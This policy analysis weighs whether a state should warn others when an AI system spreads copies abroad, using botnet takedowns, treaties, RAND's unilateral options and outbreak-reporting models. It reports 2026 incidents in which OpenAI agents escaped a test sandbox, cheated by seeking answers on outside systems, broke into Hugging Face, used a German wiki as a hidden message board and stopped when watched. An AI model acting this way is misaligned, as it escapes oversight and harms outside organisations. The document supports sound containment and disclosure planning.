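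The operation that succeeded began at the end of May 2014 and involved police from about a dozen countries. They seized servers while researchers gave the infected computers false lists of other machines to contact. In July, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the infected computers were out of the criminals' control and that the number of infections had fallen by 31%. Security researchers found a new version of the malware the same month. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom American prosecutors accused of running the network, stayed free in Russia.

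Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, infected about 1.6 million computers in the ten months before its takedown. German investigators began working on the case in August 2018, and in January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over Emotet's servers at the same time. Police then used Emotet's own update system to send the infected machines a program, which removed the malware in April. By November 2021, criminals were spreading Emotet again, partly through machines that another botnet had infected.

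These operations suggest that cooperation is possible, since states and companies acted at the same hour and even a Chinese registry joined a group led by American companies. Speed is a greater concern, because the Emotet investigation lasted more than two years and a spreading AI system would leave only days or weeks to act.

A spreading AI system differs from a botnet mainly because an infected computer in a botnet depends on instructions from elsewhere. Once the police had cut Conficker's machines off from the people controlling them, the machines were still infected but could do little harm. A copy of an AI system has its weights on the machine it runs on, so it can keep operating without outside instructions. The police may have no central server to seize and no update system through which to send a removal program, and if nobody is directing the spread, they have nobody to arrest.

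Some AI systems would be more like a botnet, with copies that depend on shared infrastructure. In the Toronto-led worm study, disconnecting the machines that ran the model would have disabled the others. Investigators should find out early whether the copies share anything they depend on, such as a payment account or a website where they leave messages.

### Legal routes for urgent help

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2004, offers the fastest formal route to foreign help. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most European countries, but not China, Russia or India. Each party must have a contact point available around the clock. The contact can arrange for a company to preserve the data on a server for at least 60 days, and help trace traffic and locate suspects.

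Such a request can go out within hours, but it may not stop any copies of the system. The treaty does not give these contacts the task of disconnecting machines, and a company can preserve a server's data while the copy on it keeps running. The contact would have to find an authority with the power to disconnect the server under the host state's law.

The treaty also concerns crimes, and its hacking offences require that a person acted intentionally. If a model copied itself without anyone intending it, there may be no offence to investigate. This may not matter much in the first days, because nobody can yet rule out that someone stole the model, so the police have good reason to open an ordinary hacking case.

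A Second Protocol to the convention, opened for signature in May 2022, adds quicker procedures for emergencies. Contact points could ask each other to obtain data from a company immediately, without a full legal request. The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, so a system that was only stealing computing power might not qualify. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and three years after it opened only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. An official should check that it is in force and binds both states before relying on it.

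The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. In October 2025, 72 states signed it in Hanoi, including China and Russia but not the United States. The treaty would create another round-the-clock network, which could help reach states outside the Budapest Convention. It is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In early 2026 it was far short of forty, so it would be unwise to count on it in an emergency now.

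The fallback is ordinary mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry sends a formal request to another's. A committee of the parties to the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that replies normally took six to 24 months. If the copies double every three days, six months is long enough for about 60 doublings, and they would run out of machines long before then. Legal assistance is useful for collecting evidence against a thief, but to get machines disconnected in time, the home state depends on host authorities or companies that are willing to act under their own rules as soon as they have the facts.

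### Drastic measures a state could take alone

A powerful state might hope to shut the system down without foreign help. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes an AI system that is spreading around the world and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe, a far more serious situation than copies on three rented servers.

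The most violent option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One detonation produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer expects large computing facilities to have significant shielding too. The pulse might therefore spare many of the data centres while damaging the power grids that people would need to respond. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

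Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety and much else. The easiest target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Of the 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other servers keep their own copies of the records, so name lookups would mostly keep working for about a day after those servers went down. After that, a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

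Disabling the routes between large networks would have a stronger effect. The United States would need to control nearly all the biggest network operators at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are based abroad. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling only the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but much of it could probably take other routes.

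Even a successful shutdown would only stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and delete them, and organise the search without the internet. Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralising the threat because a state that lifts its containment measures too early would let the remaining copies spread and coordinate again.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though still speculative. One kind would copy itself onto as many machines as possible to use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. This second tool could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only the computing power it could steal. But the tool might need so much independence to succeed that its makers could lose control of it. Both kinds would have to enter machines in other countries, so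 a state that released either without permission would have to explain it to foreign governments, in addition to the rogue system.

Vermeer concludes that unilateral measures are unlikely to work and that governments would have to rely on rapid action with partners, preferably planned before a crisis. The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which are more relevant to a small outbreak. Those measures work well at home, but to use them abroad a state must get the host state's consent or attack its territory.

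A state can take a less extreme measure on its own. Gruetzemacher's list of responses includes separating a country's networks from the rest. A home state could block traffic from the affected foreign networks and fix the security holes that the system uses. This would leave the copies running but could reduce the harm they do at home.

### When foreign help adds little

The value of foreign help (B) depends on how much harm it would prevent and how likely it is to arrive in time. Suppose a government expects to lose $10 billion if it acts alone and $4 billion if the host states remove their copies promptly, and thinks there is an even chance that they will. Then B is half of $6 billion, or $3 billion. Better defences at home reduce B, and so does any action the host states would have taken without a warning.

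B also shrinks if the home state waits too long. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. For example, foreign help that could have stopped 20 copies in a week may barely slow the spread of several thousand.

Foreign help shutting down the models would have added little during the Hugging Face attack, since the weights seem never to have left OpenAI. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes how OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a restricted test environment, then carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face. It does not mention any copying of weights. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack, days before OpenAI found evidence of the escape.

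Some AI systems that spread abroad still depend on their developer. An AI agent can install itself on a new server by copying a few text files with its instructions, perhaps 50 kilobytes in all, while it continues to send its queries to the developer's model. Even if such agents turned up in 30 countries, the developer could disable all of them by refusing their queries. Foreign help becomes valuable if the agents can switch to an open-weight model, because then no single company can cut them off.

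Host states that refuse to help are a harder problem. A government may have stolen the weights itself, or may want to study a rival's best model before anyone deletes it. Warning that government exposes the home state to most of the harm of disclosure without getting it any help. Its refusal also makes other states' cooperation less valuable. If a fifth of the copies run in a country that will not act, deleting every copy elsewhere removes 80%, and if the number of copies doubles every three days, it returns to its old level in about seven days. The other states would have to keep removing copies every week or block traffic from that country.

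A willing host state may also be unable to help. A Delft study of the Conficker clean-up found that national centres for fighting botnets had made no visible difference to the number of infected machines. Copies on household devices would be similarly hard to remove, since the host state would have to reach thousands of owners who had noticed nothing. Copies on a few rented servers are much easier to shut down. A small country without specialists could let the home state's engineers guide the work remotely, provided that its own authorities had the legal power to disconnect the machines.

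## Estimating the chance and price of being found out

Each copy abroad uses someone else's computer and network, and the host state can seize the disk that holds its weights. A government that hides its own records of an accident still cannot retrieve this evidence from other countries, and the evidence grows as the system spreads.

### Who could reveal it

| Who | What they can see | What might keep them quiet |
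|---|---|---|
| Victims of attacks by the copies | Break-ins, stolen data, the attacker's tools | Embarrassment; not knowing who attacked them |
| Cloud companies and internet providers | Customer accounts, chip usage, large transfers | Customers' privacy; a request from the home state |
| Security researchers | Traces on public websites, samples of software | Very little, since publishing builds their reputation |
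| Employees of the developer or the home government | Possibly the whole story | Secrecy rules; fear of losing their jobs |
| Foreign intelligence services | Intercepted messages, seized machines | The need to protect sources; a wish to study the model |

A foreign intelligence service that finds a copy of the system may tell only its own government. The home state could then keep guarding a secret that a rival already knows and can reveal whenever it chooses.

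Researchers and employees exposed one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026. In May, the company's agents began using DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that two outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the report.

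OpenAI's response helped the researchers identify the company, because they noticed its employees repeatedly visiting the site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site. A home state that quietly inspects copies abroad, or switches them off, could leave similar evidence.

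### Putting a number on the exposure chance

Suppose copies are running in n host states, and each state independently has a chance q of noticing them and tracing them to the home state. The exposure chance is then

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each of ten host states has a 10% chance of finding out, the probability that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of exposure is about 65%.

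| Chance for each state | 3 host states | 10 host states | 30 host states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

Other sources of exposure add to this. If there is also a 20% chance that an employee talks, the 65% becomes 72%.

In practice, the states' chances of noticing the system are not independent. A copy that hides well in one country will probably hide well in the next, and many governments rely on the same few security companies. Suppose the system is equally likely to be poorly hidden, which gives each state a 19% chance of noticing it, or well hidden, which gives each a 1% chance. The average for each state is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten states notices falls from 65% to 49%. If all ten relied on a single company's scans, that chance would be 10%.

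Dependence also makes a discovery harder to contain. A few hours after the report on the German wiki came out, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He soon found more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), his group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites within a week, though nobody has independently confirmed much of it. Reuters reported that investigators had found traces on the personal sites of two Polish tech workers. A government that hopes to admit only what one host state has found could likewise be overtaken by discoveries elsewhere.

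The chance of exposure also rises with time, and it rises faster if the copies are multiplying. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the event on any given day. Ten copies that do not multiply have a 10% chance of exposing it within 10 days and an 18% chance within 20. If they double every three days instead, the chance is about 33% within 10 days and 99% within 20. An official who estimates p should therefore always state the date by which exposure would occur.

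### How the Hugging Face intrusion came out

The best-documented case of 2026 is the attack on Hugging Face, which was an intrusion rather than self-replication. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the models tried to cheat by looking for the answers on outside systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company had detected the break-in earlier that week, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions and told law enforcement, but still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk.

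OpenAI made the connection four days later. Its staff had found Hugging Face login details during their own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have learned of the problem much earlier. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another missed chance in June.

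| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a hidden message board and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by early that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account | The public and the police, but not who was responsible |
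| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | Everyone |

Foo (2026) quoted a European Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI must have told the Commission about its role on 20 or 21 July, since it did not know of its role earlier. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also writes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act.

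These warnings came from companies, and none of these accounts mentions a warning from the US government to another government. American police may have known of the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* says that Hugging Face contacted the FBI, while Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, mentions local police. Booth notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The state laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

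A home state can therefore lose control of the secret through its own companies. A developer that sells its models in Europe may have to report incidents to the European Commission even if its own government wants them kept secret. But this duty does not ensure that every incident is reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had not filed a report on an incident involving RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers had revealed the incident. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that a report had arrived.

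The most useful detail for an official estimating p is that detecting the attack was easier than identifying the attacker. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days but needed OpenAI's help to learn whose models were responsible. A host state that finds a running copy can identify its source more easily, because it can compare the weights with those of known models. If the model is unreleased, though, the developer may be the only one able to recognise the weights.

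### Three governments that kept quiet

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff soon found that the contamination came from outside the plant. Swedish scientists used the mixture of radioactive substances and the wind direction to trace it to a reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, but that evening Moscow television announced one in a statement of a few sentences.

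The secret lasted less than three days, and the Soviet government had little chance of keeping it once the wind carried the fallout over other countries. Its silence also allowed exaggerated reports to spread. An American news agency reported 2,000 deaths, when the true number at that point was two. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

Some of the damage was reversible. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident. Many of the experts found it surprisingly frank, though it blamed the operators and played down flaws in the reactor's design. The accident also led to an international convention on early notification.

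China concealed SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, for longer. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, recounts that the World Health Organization (WHO) received an early alert from its internet monitoring system on 27 November, but the Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for more information. After reports in the Hong Kong press, the WHO asked again on 10 February 2003. China then confirmed the outbreak and said it was under control. The WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March.

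The government went on understating the outbreak in the capital. On 3 April, health minister Zhang Wenkang announced that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew from colleagues that a single army hospital had about 60 cases and seven deaths. He wrote to two television stations, but neither broadcast the information. *Time* magazine published it a few days later. On 20 April, the government dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's count from 37 cases to 339.

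SARS spread to thirty countries and killed more than 700 people. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* gives an estimate of $40 billion for its economic cost. Only part of this harm is the concealment penalty, because a frightening new disease would have done some damage even under an honest government. The penalty includes the infections that an earlier warning would have prevented, the extra fear caused by unreliable figures, and the loss of trust in China's later statements.

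Denial did Russia much less harm in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance produced in nuclear reactors. French experts traced the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service confirmed high readings near Mayak, a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that Mayak was the source. A Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite that had burned up in the atmosphere. In 2019, a large group of European scientists concluded that the release had most likely come from Mayak. Russia did not accept this conclusion and faced few visible consequences.

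This denial did Russia little harm, for several reasons. The radiation over Europe was too weak to hurt anyone, so no foreign government had victims to answer to. The cloud drifted away within weeks, nobody could inspect Mayak without Russia's permission, and Russia needed no foreign help.

A spreading AI system would usually resemble Chernobyl or SARS more than the ruthenium release. Running copies continue to do damage, and host states can examine them without asking the home state. Ruthenium is a better comparison for an open-weight model. Anyone could have downloaded the model and set it loose, so the home state could deny responsibility even after investigators had identified the weights.

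### Why being caught costs extra

Part of the concealment penalty (R) is that host states will blame the home state for damage they could have prevented with an earlier warning. Another part is that foreign officials will suspect a government that hid one outbreak of hiding others, and will assume the worst about whatever it has not yet explained.

The OpenAI cases help to separate this penalty from the disclosure cost (C). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after connecting it to its own models, and Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked the company for its collaboration. The wiki incident did much less damage, but it caused anger because OpenAI had kept quiet about it. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer. Ryan promised hearings if his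 party won the House. The wiki incident also revived doubts about the Hugging Face attack's outside review, whose terms OpenAI had set.

Some of OpenAI's troubles would have come anyway. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The investigations concern attacks that both companies disclosed, so they belong mainly to C.

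For states, the main theory of R comes from research on threats. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argues that states usually tell the truth in disputes because they want others to believe them next time. If a state threatens to fight and then backs down, its opponents take its next threat less seriously. For example, Sartori argues that China's unfulfilled threat to take Taiwan helped persuade American leaders to ignore its warnings in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War.

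Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith, in *Honest Threats* (2002), ask whether a reputation for lying belongs to the country or to its leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens can restore their country's credibility by removing whoever lied. A leader who expects this has a stronger reason to be honest, so others have more reason to believe leaders whom citizens can easily remove. The dismissals in Beijing in April 2003 followed a similar logic, although the party, not voters, made the decision. By removing two officials, the government could blame them for the false figures.

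Both theories concern threats of war and need some care when applied to accidents, because a threat is a statement, while a state that hides an AI outbreak may say nothing. A simple calculation shows when exposure should hurt most. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is an 80% chance that the home state is honest about such events, then learns that it hid one. If a dishonest state is six times as likely as an honest one to be caught hiding an event, the odds that the home state is honest fall from 4:1 to 4:6, a probability of 40%.

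| Situation | Belief in the state's honesty before | After exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state, clear concealment | 80% | 40% |
| Distrusted state, clear concealment | 20% | 4% |
| Trusted state that may not have known | 80% | 73% |

The trusted state loses 40 percentage points, while the distrusted state loses only 16. Reputation therefore does little to restrain a government that is already distrusted. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, yet within twenty months it signed a major treaty with the United States on nuclear missiles. The treaty relied on inspections, so American negotiators had to take little on trust. A distrusted state may still have a reason to disclose if it wants to become more credible or needs help from governments that will check its claims themselves.

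The last row assumes that honest states often stay silent because they do not know of the event, so a dishonest state is only one and a half times as likely as an honest one to be found in this position. OpenAI could truthfully have given that excuse between 16 and 20 July. But whether the excuse holds depends on what later investigations find, and here they found the warnings of May and June. A home government that learned of the event from its developer will have phone records, emails and officials who remember the call. If it issues a flat denial, it also can no longer blame its silence on ignorance.

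### A monitor that can publish without consent

During SARS, the WHO had information from its own sources, but its rules did not allow it to publish news of an outbreak without the affected state's consent. Its members changed this in 2005 by revising the International Health Regulations, and the new rules took effect in 2007. Ge studied whether the power to publish made governments more willing to report.

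Her model has three players. The government of the affected state sees how serious an outbreak is and decides whether to report it. The WHO also sees this and decides whether to publish. Other countries then decide how much help to send (m) and how severely to restrict travel and trade (b). For a serious outbreak, the affected government's loss is

(1 − m) + b + ε

where ε is a small reputational cost that it pays only if the WHO contradicts it. Once other countries are sure that the outbreak is serious, they choose

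m = (1 + α) / γ and b = (1 − α) / λ

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the affected state is connected with other states, and γ and λ reflect how expensive it is for those states to help or restrict it. They send more help to a close partner and restrict it less, because its losses also hurt them.

With γ = 4, λ = 2 and ε = 0.05 as illustrative values, the affected government's losses are as follows.

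| Affected state | It reports | It stays silent and the WHO cannot publish | It stays silent and the WHO publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely connected (α = 0.9) | 0.575 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Isolated (α = 0.1) | 1.175 | 1 | 1.225 |

The well-connected state reports in either case because it gains more from help than it loses from restrictions. The isolated state prefers to stay silent unless it expects the WHO to publish anyway, in which case it does slightly better by reporting first. The WHO loses something by overriding a member, so it does so only when it expects the benefit of other countries' response to outweigh that loss.

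Ge tested this with the WHO's published outbreak reports for 151 countries between 1996 and 2019. She measured isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States at the United Nations. After the reform, isolated countries' reporting rose compared with that of well-connected ones. In her largest estimate based on current voting, a country that would otherwise have had one report in a year would have about 1.8 if it were one unit further from the United States on the voting scale. She found no such increase for countries isolated from China or Russia.

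The size of the effect is uncertain. Ge's estimates are several times larger when she allows each country its own trend over time, and some of the estimates without those trends are too weak to rely on. The number of reports also measures willingness to disclose only indirectly, since the WHO can now publish by itself, but the result held when Ge removed reports that showed no sign of government cooperation. The WHO's power to publish did not end concealment, however. The Transparency Policy Project notes that China failed to act on early signs of COVID-19 in 2019 and refused American scientists permission to visit in January 2020.

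No organisation has a comparable role for AI. Such an organisation would need a way to detect incidents without the developer's help and the authority to publish. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues proposed an international monitor independent of AI companies and of any single government. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of traces that outsiders could look for, such as leaked access keys, typical phrases and unusual network traffic.

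The most promising method that Bollinger and colleagues propose would probably miss the copies that matter most here. They suggest watching traffic to the few cloud companies that answer queries to the most advanced models. That could reveal an agent that depends on its developer's servers, but a copy running on its own weights doesn't need to send such queries. They rate replication across infrastructure as difficult for outsiders to detect, and much easier to detect with regulators' access to companies' data. They also accept that no one can detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone.

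The AI Office has some of the necessary legal power, since it can demand information from developers and punish them for incomplete answers. But it learned of the wiki incident only afterwards. The Next Web points out that outside researchers found the incident, and that a system which relies on developers to report is weak when they do not notice a problem. The law also may not cover models that a developer has never released, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Volunteers can publish whatever they find, but they cannot inspect a cloud company's records, and a government can dismiss their findings as guesswork.

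The AI Office and outside researchers could cover part of the WHO's role if they worked together, at least for companies that operate in Europe. They would have much less reach over, for example, an AI system that escaped from a Chinese military laboratory. The countries most likely to be home states are the United States and China, and judging by Ge's model, a global monitor that depended on them for money or data would have much to lose by contradicting either. Both countries might also fear losing a technological lead more than they fear trade restrictions, and Ge's model does not include that loss.

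### Why a confession loses value with time

A home state that warns others promptly shows that it will share even embarrassing news. If it waits three weeks, the warning also reveals the delay, and host states will ask what the copies did in the meantime. The home state may therefore face part of the penalty for concealment even if it comes forward voluntarily.

A government that waits may also lose the chance to come forward first. In the earlier example of ten copies that double every three days, the chance that someone else reveals the event within 10 days is one in three. Once that happens, the government can still confirm what others have found, but it gets little credit. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident just a day after the news report, yet the public discussion was about the weeks before.

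Reporting first also lets the affected state shape the first account, according to Ge. If the WHO overrides a silent government, other countries may conclude that the outbreak must be severe for the WHO to take such a step. They may then respond more harshly than they would have to the government's own report. Similarly, a home state that announces twenty copies of an AI system on rented servers gives other states a number to check, but if a foreign intelligence service announces the first copy, other states have to guess how many more there are.

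A disclosure loses much of its value if it covers only part of what the state knows. OpenAI's long report of 26 August covered the Hugging Face attack but left out the wiki incident, which company officials probably knew about by then. A spokesperson said the two were unrelated. But nine days later, the news about the wiki made people question the earlier disclosure as well. A home state that warns others about one group of copies should therefore mention any others it knows of, or at least say that it is still looking.

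## Weighing disclosure against silence, with numbers

An official with rough estimates of the value of help (B), the chance of exposure (p), the penalty for concealment (R) and the cost of disclosure (C) still has to combine them into a decision. Economists have modelled similar choices by governments deciding whether to report a disease outbreak and by offenders deciding whether to confess.

### When countries report outbreaks

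*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) describes a country whose tests have found a small outbreak. No other country can see the results. If the government reports them, the WHO sends medical help, but other countries restrict trade and travel. If it keeps quiet, it avoids the restrictions for now, but the outbreak is more likely to grow into an epidemic that nobody could hide. In the basic model, the tests can miss an outbreak but never raise a false alarm.

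The government reports when the restrictions would cost it no more than the help is worth:

S ≤ D × E

Here S is the government's loss from the restrictions, D is how much the help reduces the chance of an epidemic, and E is the government's loss from an epidemic. Suppose help cuts the chance from 40% to 10%, and E is 100, made up of 80 for the deaths and 20 for later restrictions. The help is then worth 30, so the government reports if S is less than 30. A government that gives its citizens' deaths half weight would put E at 60 and the value of the help at 18, so it would stay silent if S were 20.

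The restrictions that follow a country's report of a disease can cost it more than the disease itself. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

Other countries sometimes impose restrictions on suspicion alone, which makes reporting more attractive because a country that stays silent may face them anyway. If there is a one-in-four chance that restrictions costing 20 will come without a report, reporting adds only 15 to the expected cost. Even the government that gives deaths half weight would then report, since help is worth 18 to it.

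Laxminarayan and Malani expect penalties for concealing an outbreak to deter little, because the WHO can confirm the concealment only after an epidemic has begun, when the country has little left to lose. A state whose AI system has spread abroad may still have a healthy economy and many agreements it values, so a penalty could deter it more.

Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested these ideas on meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Countries then had reason to fear that reporting cases would cause trouble for their pilgrims. Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by about five percentage points a year. In 1996, international agencies began supplying subsidised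 vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and the share rose by about six points a year.

The fall was much smaller in the region where meningitis is common, because countries there could not credibly claim to have no cases. This fits the idea that countries report more honestly when concealment is likely to be exposed. The evidence for the Saudi rule's effect weakened when Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, and it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of help. They caution that such data cannot prove causes, and the WHO standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine supply began.

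### When offenders report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, model people who can gain from a harmful act. Checks cost money, so an authority checks only some of these people and fines those it catches. Kaplow and Shavell add the option to confess, pay a smaller fine and avoid the check. If the full fine is $100,000 and the chance of a check is 20%, silence costs an offender $20,000 on average, so the offender confesses if the fine for confessing is no more than that.

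The main result is that the authority can set the fine for confessing at exactly $20,000 without making the offence any more attractive, and it then no longer has to check anyone who has confessed. Cautious offenders would pay somewhat more than $20,000 to avoid the risk of the full fine.

Many offenders still stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, or that offenders may underestimate the chance of a check, not know they have broken a rule, or have good reason to think nobody will look. Any of these could be true of a home state.

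Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds the benefit of cleanup. A polluter that keeps quiet cleans up only if the authority catches it, so an early report also limits the damage. Foreign help likewise limits the damage for a home state, except that the host states do most of the cleanup.

Unlike polluters, governments that confess have no authority above them that can promise a lighter penalty. The consequences depend on how other governments react, and those governments have not agreed to be lenient with a state that comes forward.

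### A rule for disclosure

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let H be the domestic harm the home state expects without foreign help.

Silence costs H + p(C + R).

Disclosure costs H − B + C.

H is part of both costs, so it makes no difference to the choice. Disclosure is cheaper when

B + pR > (1 − p)C

The right-hand side is smaller than C because a silent state will probably incur some or all of C anyway. If C is 100 and the chance of exposure is 80%, a silent state already expects to lose 80, so disclosure adds only 20 to its expected loss. The left-hand side contains the benefits of disclosure, which are the help the state receives and the penalty it no longer risks.

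The rule combines the two published models. Written as C − B < p(C + R), it compares a certain smaller penalty with a possible larger one, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. If R is zero, it matches the rule for a country that may face restrictions on suspicion alone.

The two choices cost the same when the exposure chance is

p* = (C − B) / (C + R)

Above this break-even chance, the state does better to disclose. The table gives p* for a disclosure cost of 100.

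| Value of help (B) | R = 0 | R = 60 | R = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 62.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 32% |
| 60 | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the help a state would get by disclosing at least offsets the harm disclosure would do to it, the state should disclose no matter how unlikely exposure is. If nobody can help and nobody punishes concealment, it has no reason to disclose unless it is certain that others will find out.

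Extra help changes the decision more than an equal increase in the penalty, because the state incurs the penalty only if others find out. From B = 20 and R = 60, raising B by 20 lowers the break-even chance from 50% to 37.5%, while raising R by 20 lowers it only to 44%. Host states that want early warnings may therefore achieve more by preparing to help quickly than by threatening punishment.

An official often needs only a rough figure for p. If B and R are both 60, the break-even chance is 25%, so advisers who disagree about whether p is 40% or 70% can still agree to disclose.

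The period over which they estimate p can matter more. In the earlier example of ten copies that double every three days, the chance of exposure was about 33% within 10 days and 99% within 20. With B = 20 and R = 60, an official who looks 10 days ahead would stay silent, and one who looks 20 days ahead would disclose. Looking further ahead is usually better, unless a few days of secrecy are valuable in themselves, for instance because the developer needs them to fix a security hole.

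### When the alarm may be false

Early evidence may be wrong. A developer might mistake a customer's legitimate open-weight model for its own, or a log error for a transfer of weights. Let q now be the probability that the spread is real, and F the cost of a false alarm, which includes embarrassment, the host states' wasted effort and their lower trust in the next warning. The state should disclose when

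q[B + pR − (1 − p)C] > (1 − q)F

The bracket is what the state gains by disclosing a real event. Suppose q is 0.6, p is 0.5, B is 60, C is 100 and R is 60. The bracket is then 60 + 30 − 50, or 40, and multiplying it by q gives an expected gain of 24. The expected loss from a false alarm is 0.4 × F, so the state should disclose if F is below 60.

Disclosure is much harder to justify when the evidence is weaker. In early 2004, a WHO officer collected 40 rumours of disease outbreaks in the western Pacific, and 31 were false. If a warning about a spreading AI system were only as reliable as those rumours, q would be about 0.23, and the state should disclose only if F were below about 12. A developer's own logs should be better evidence than a rumour, but an anonymous tip might not be.

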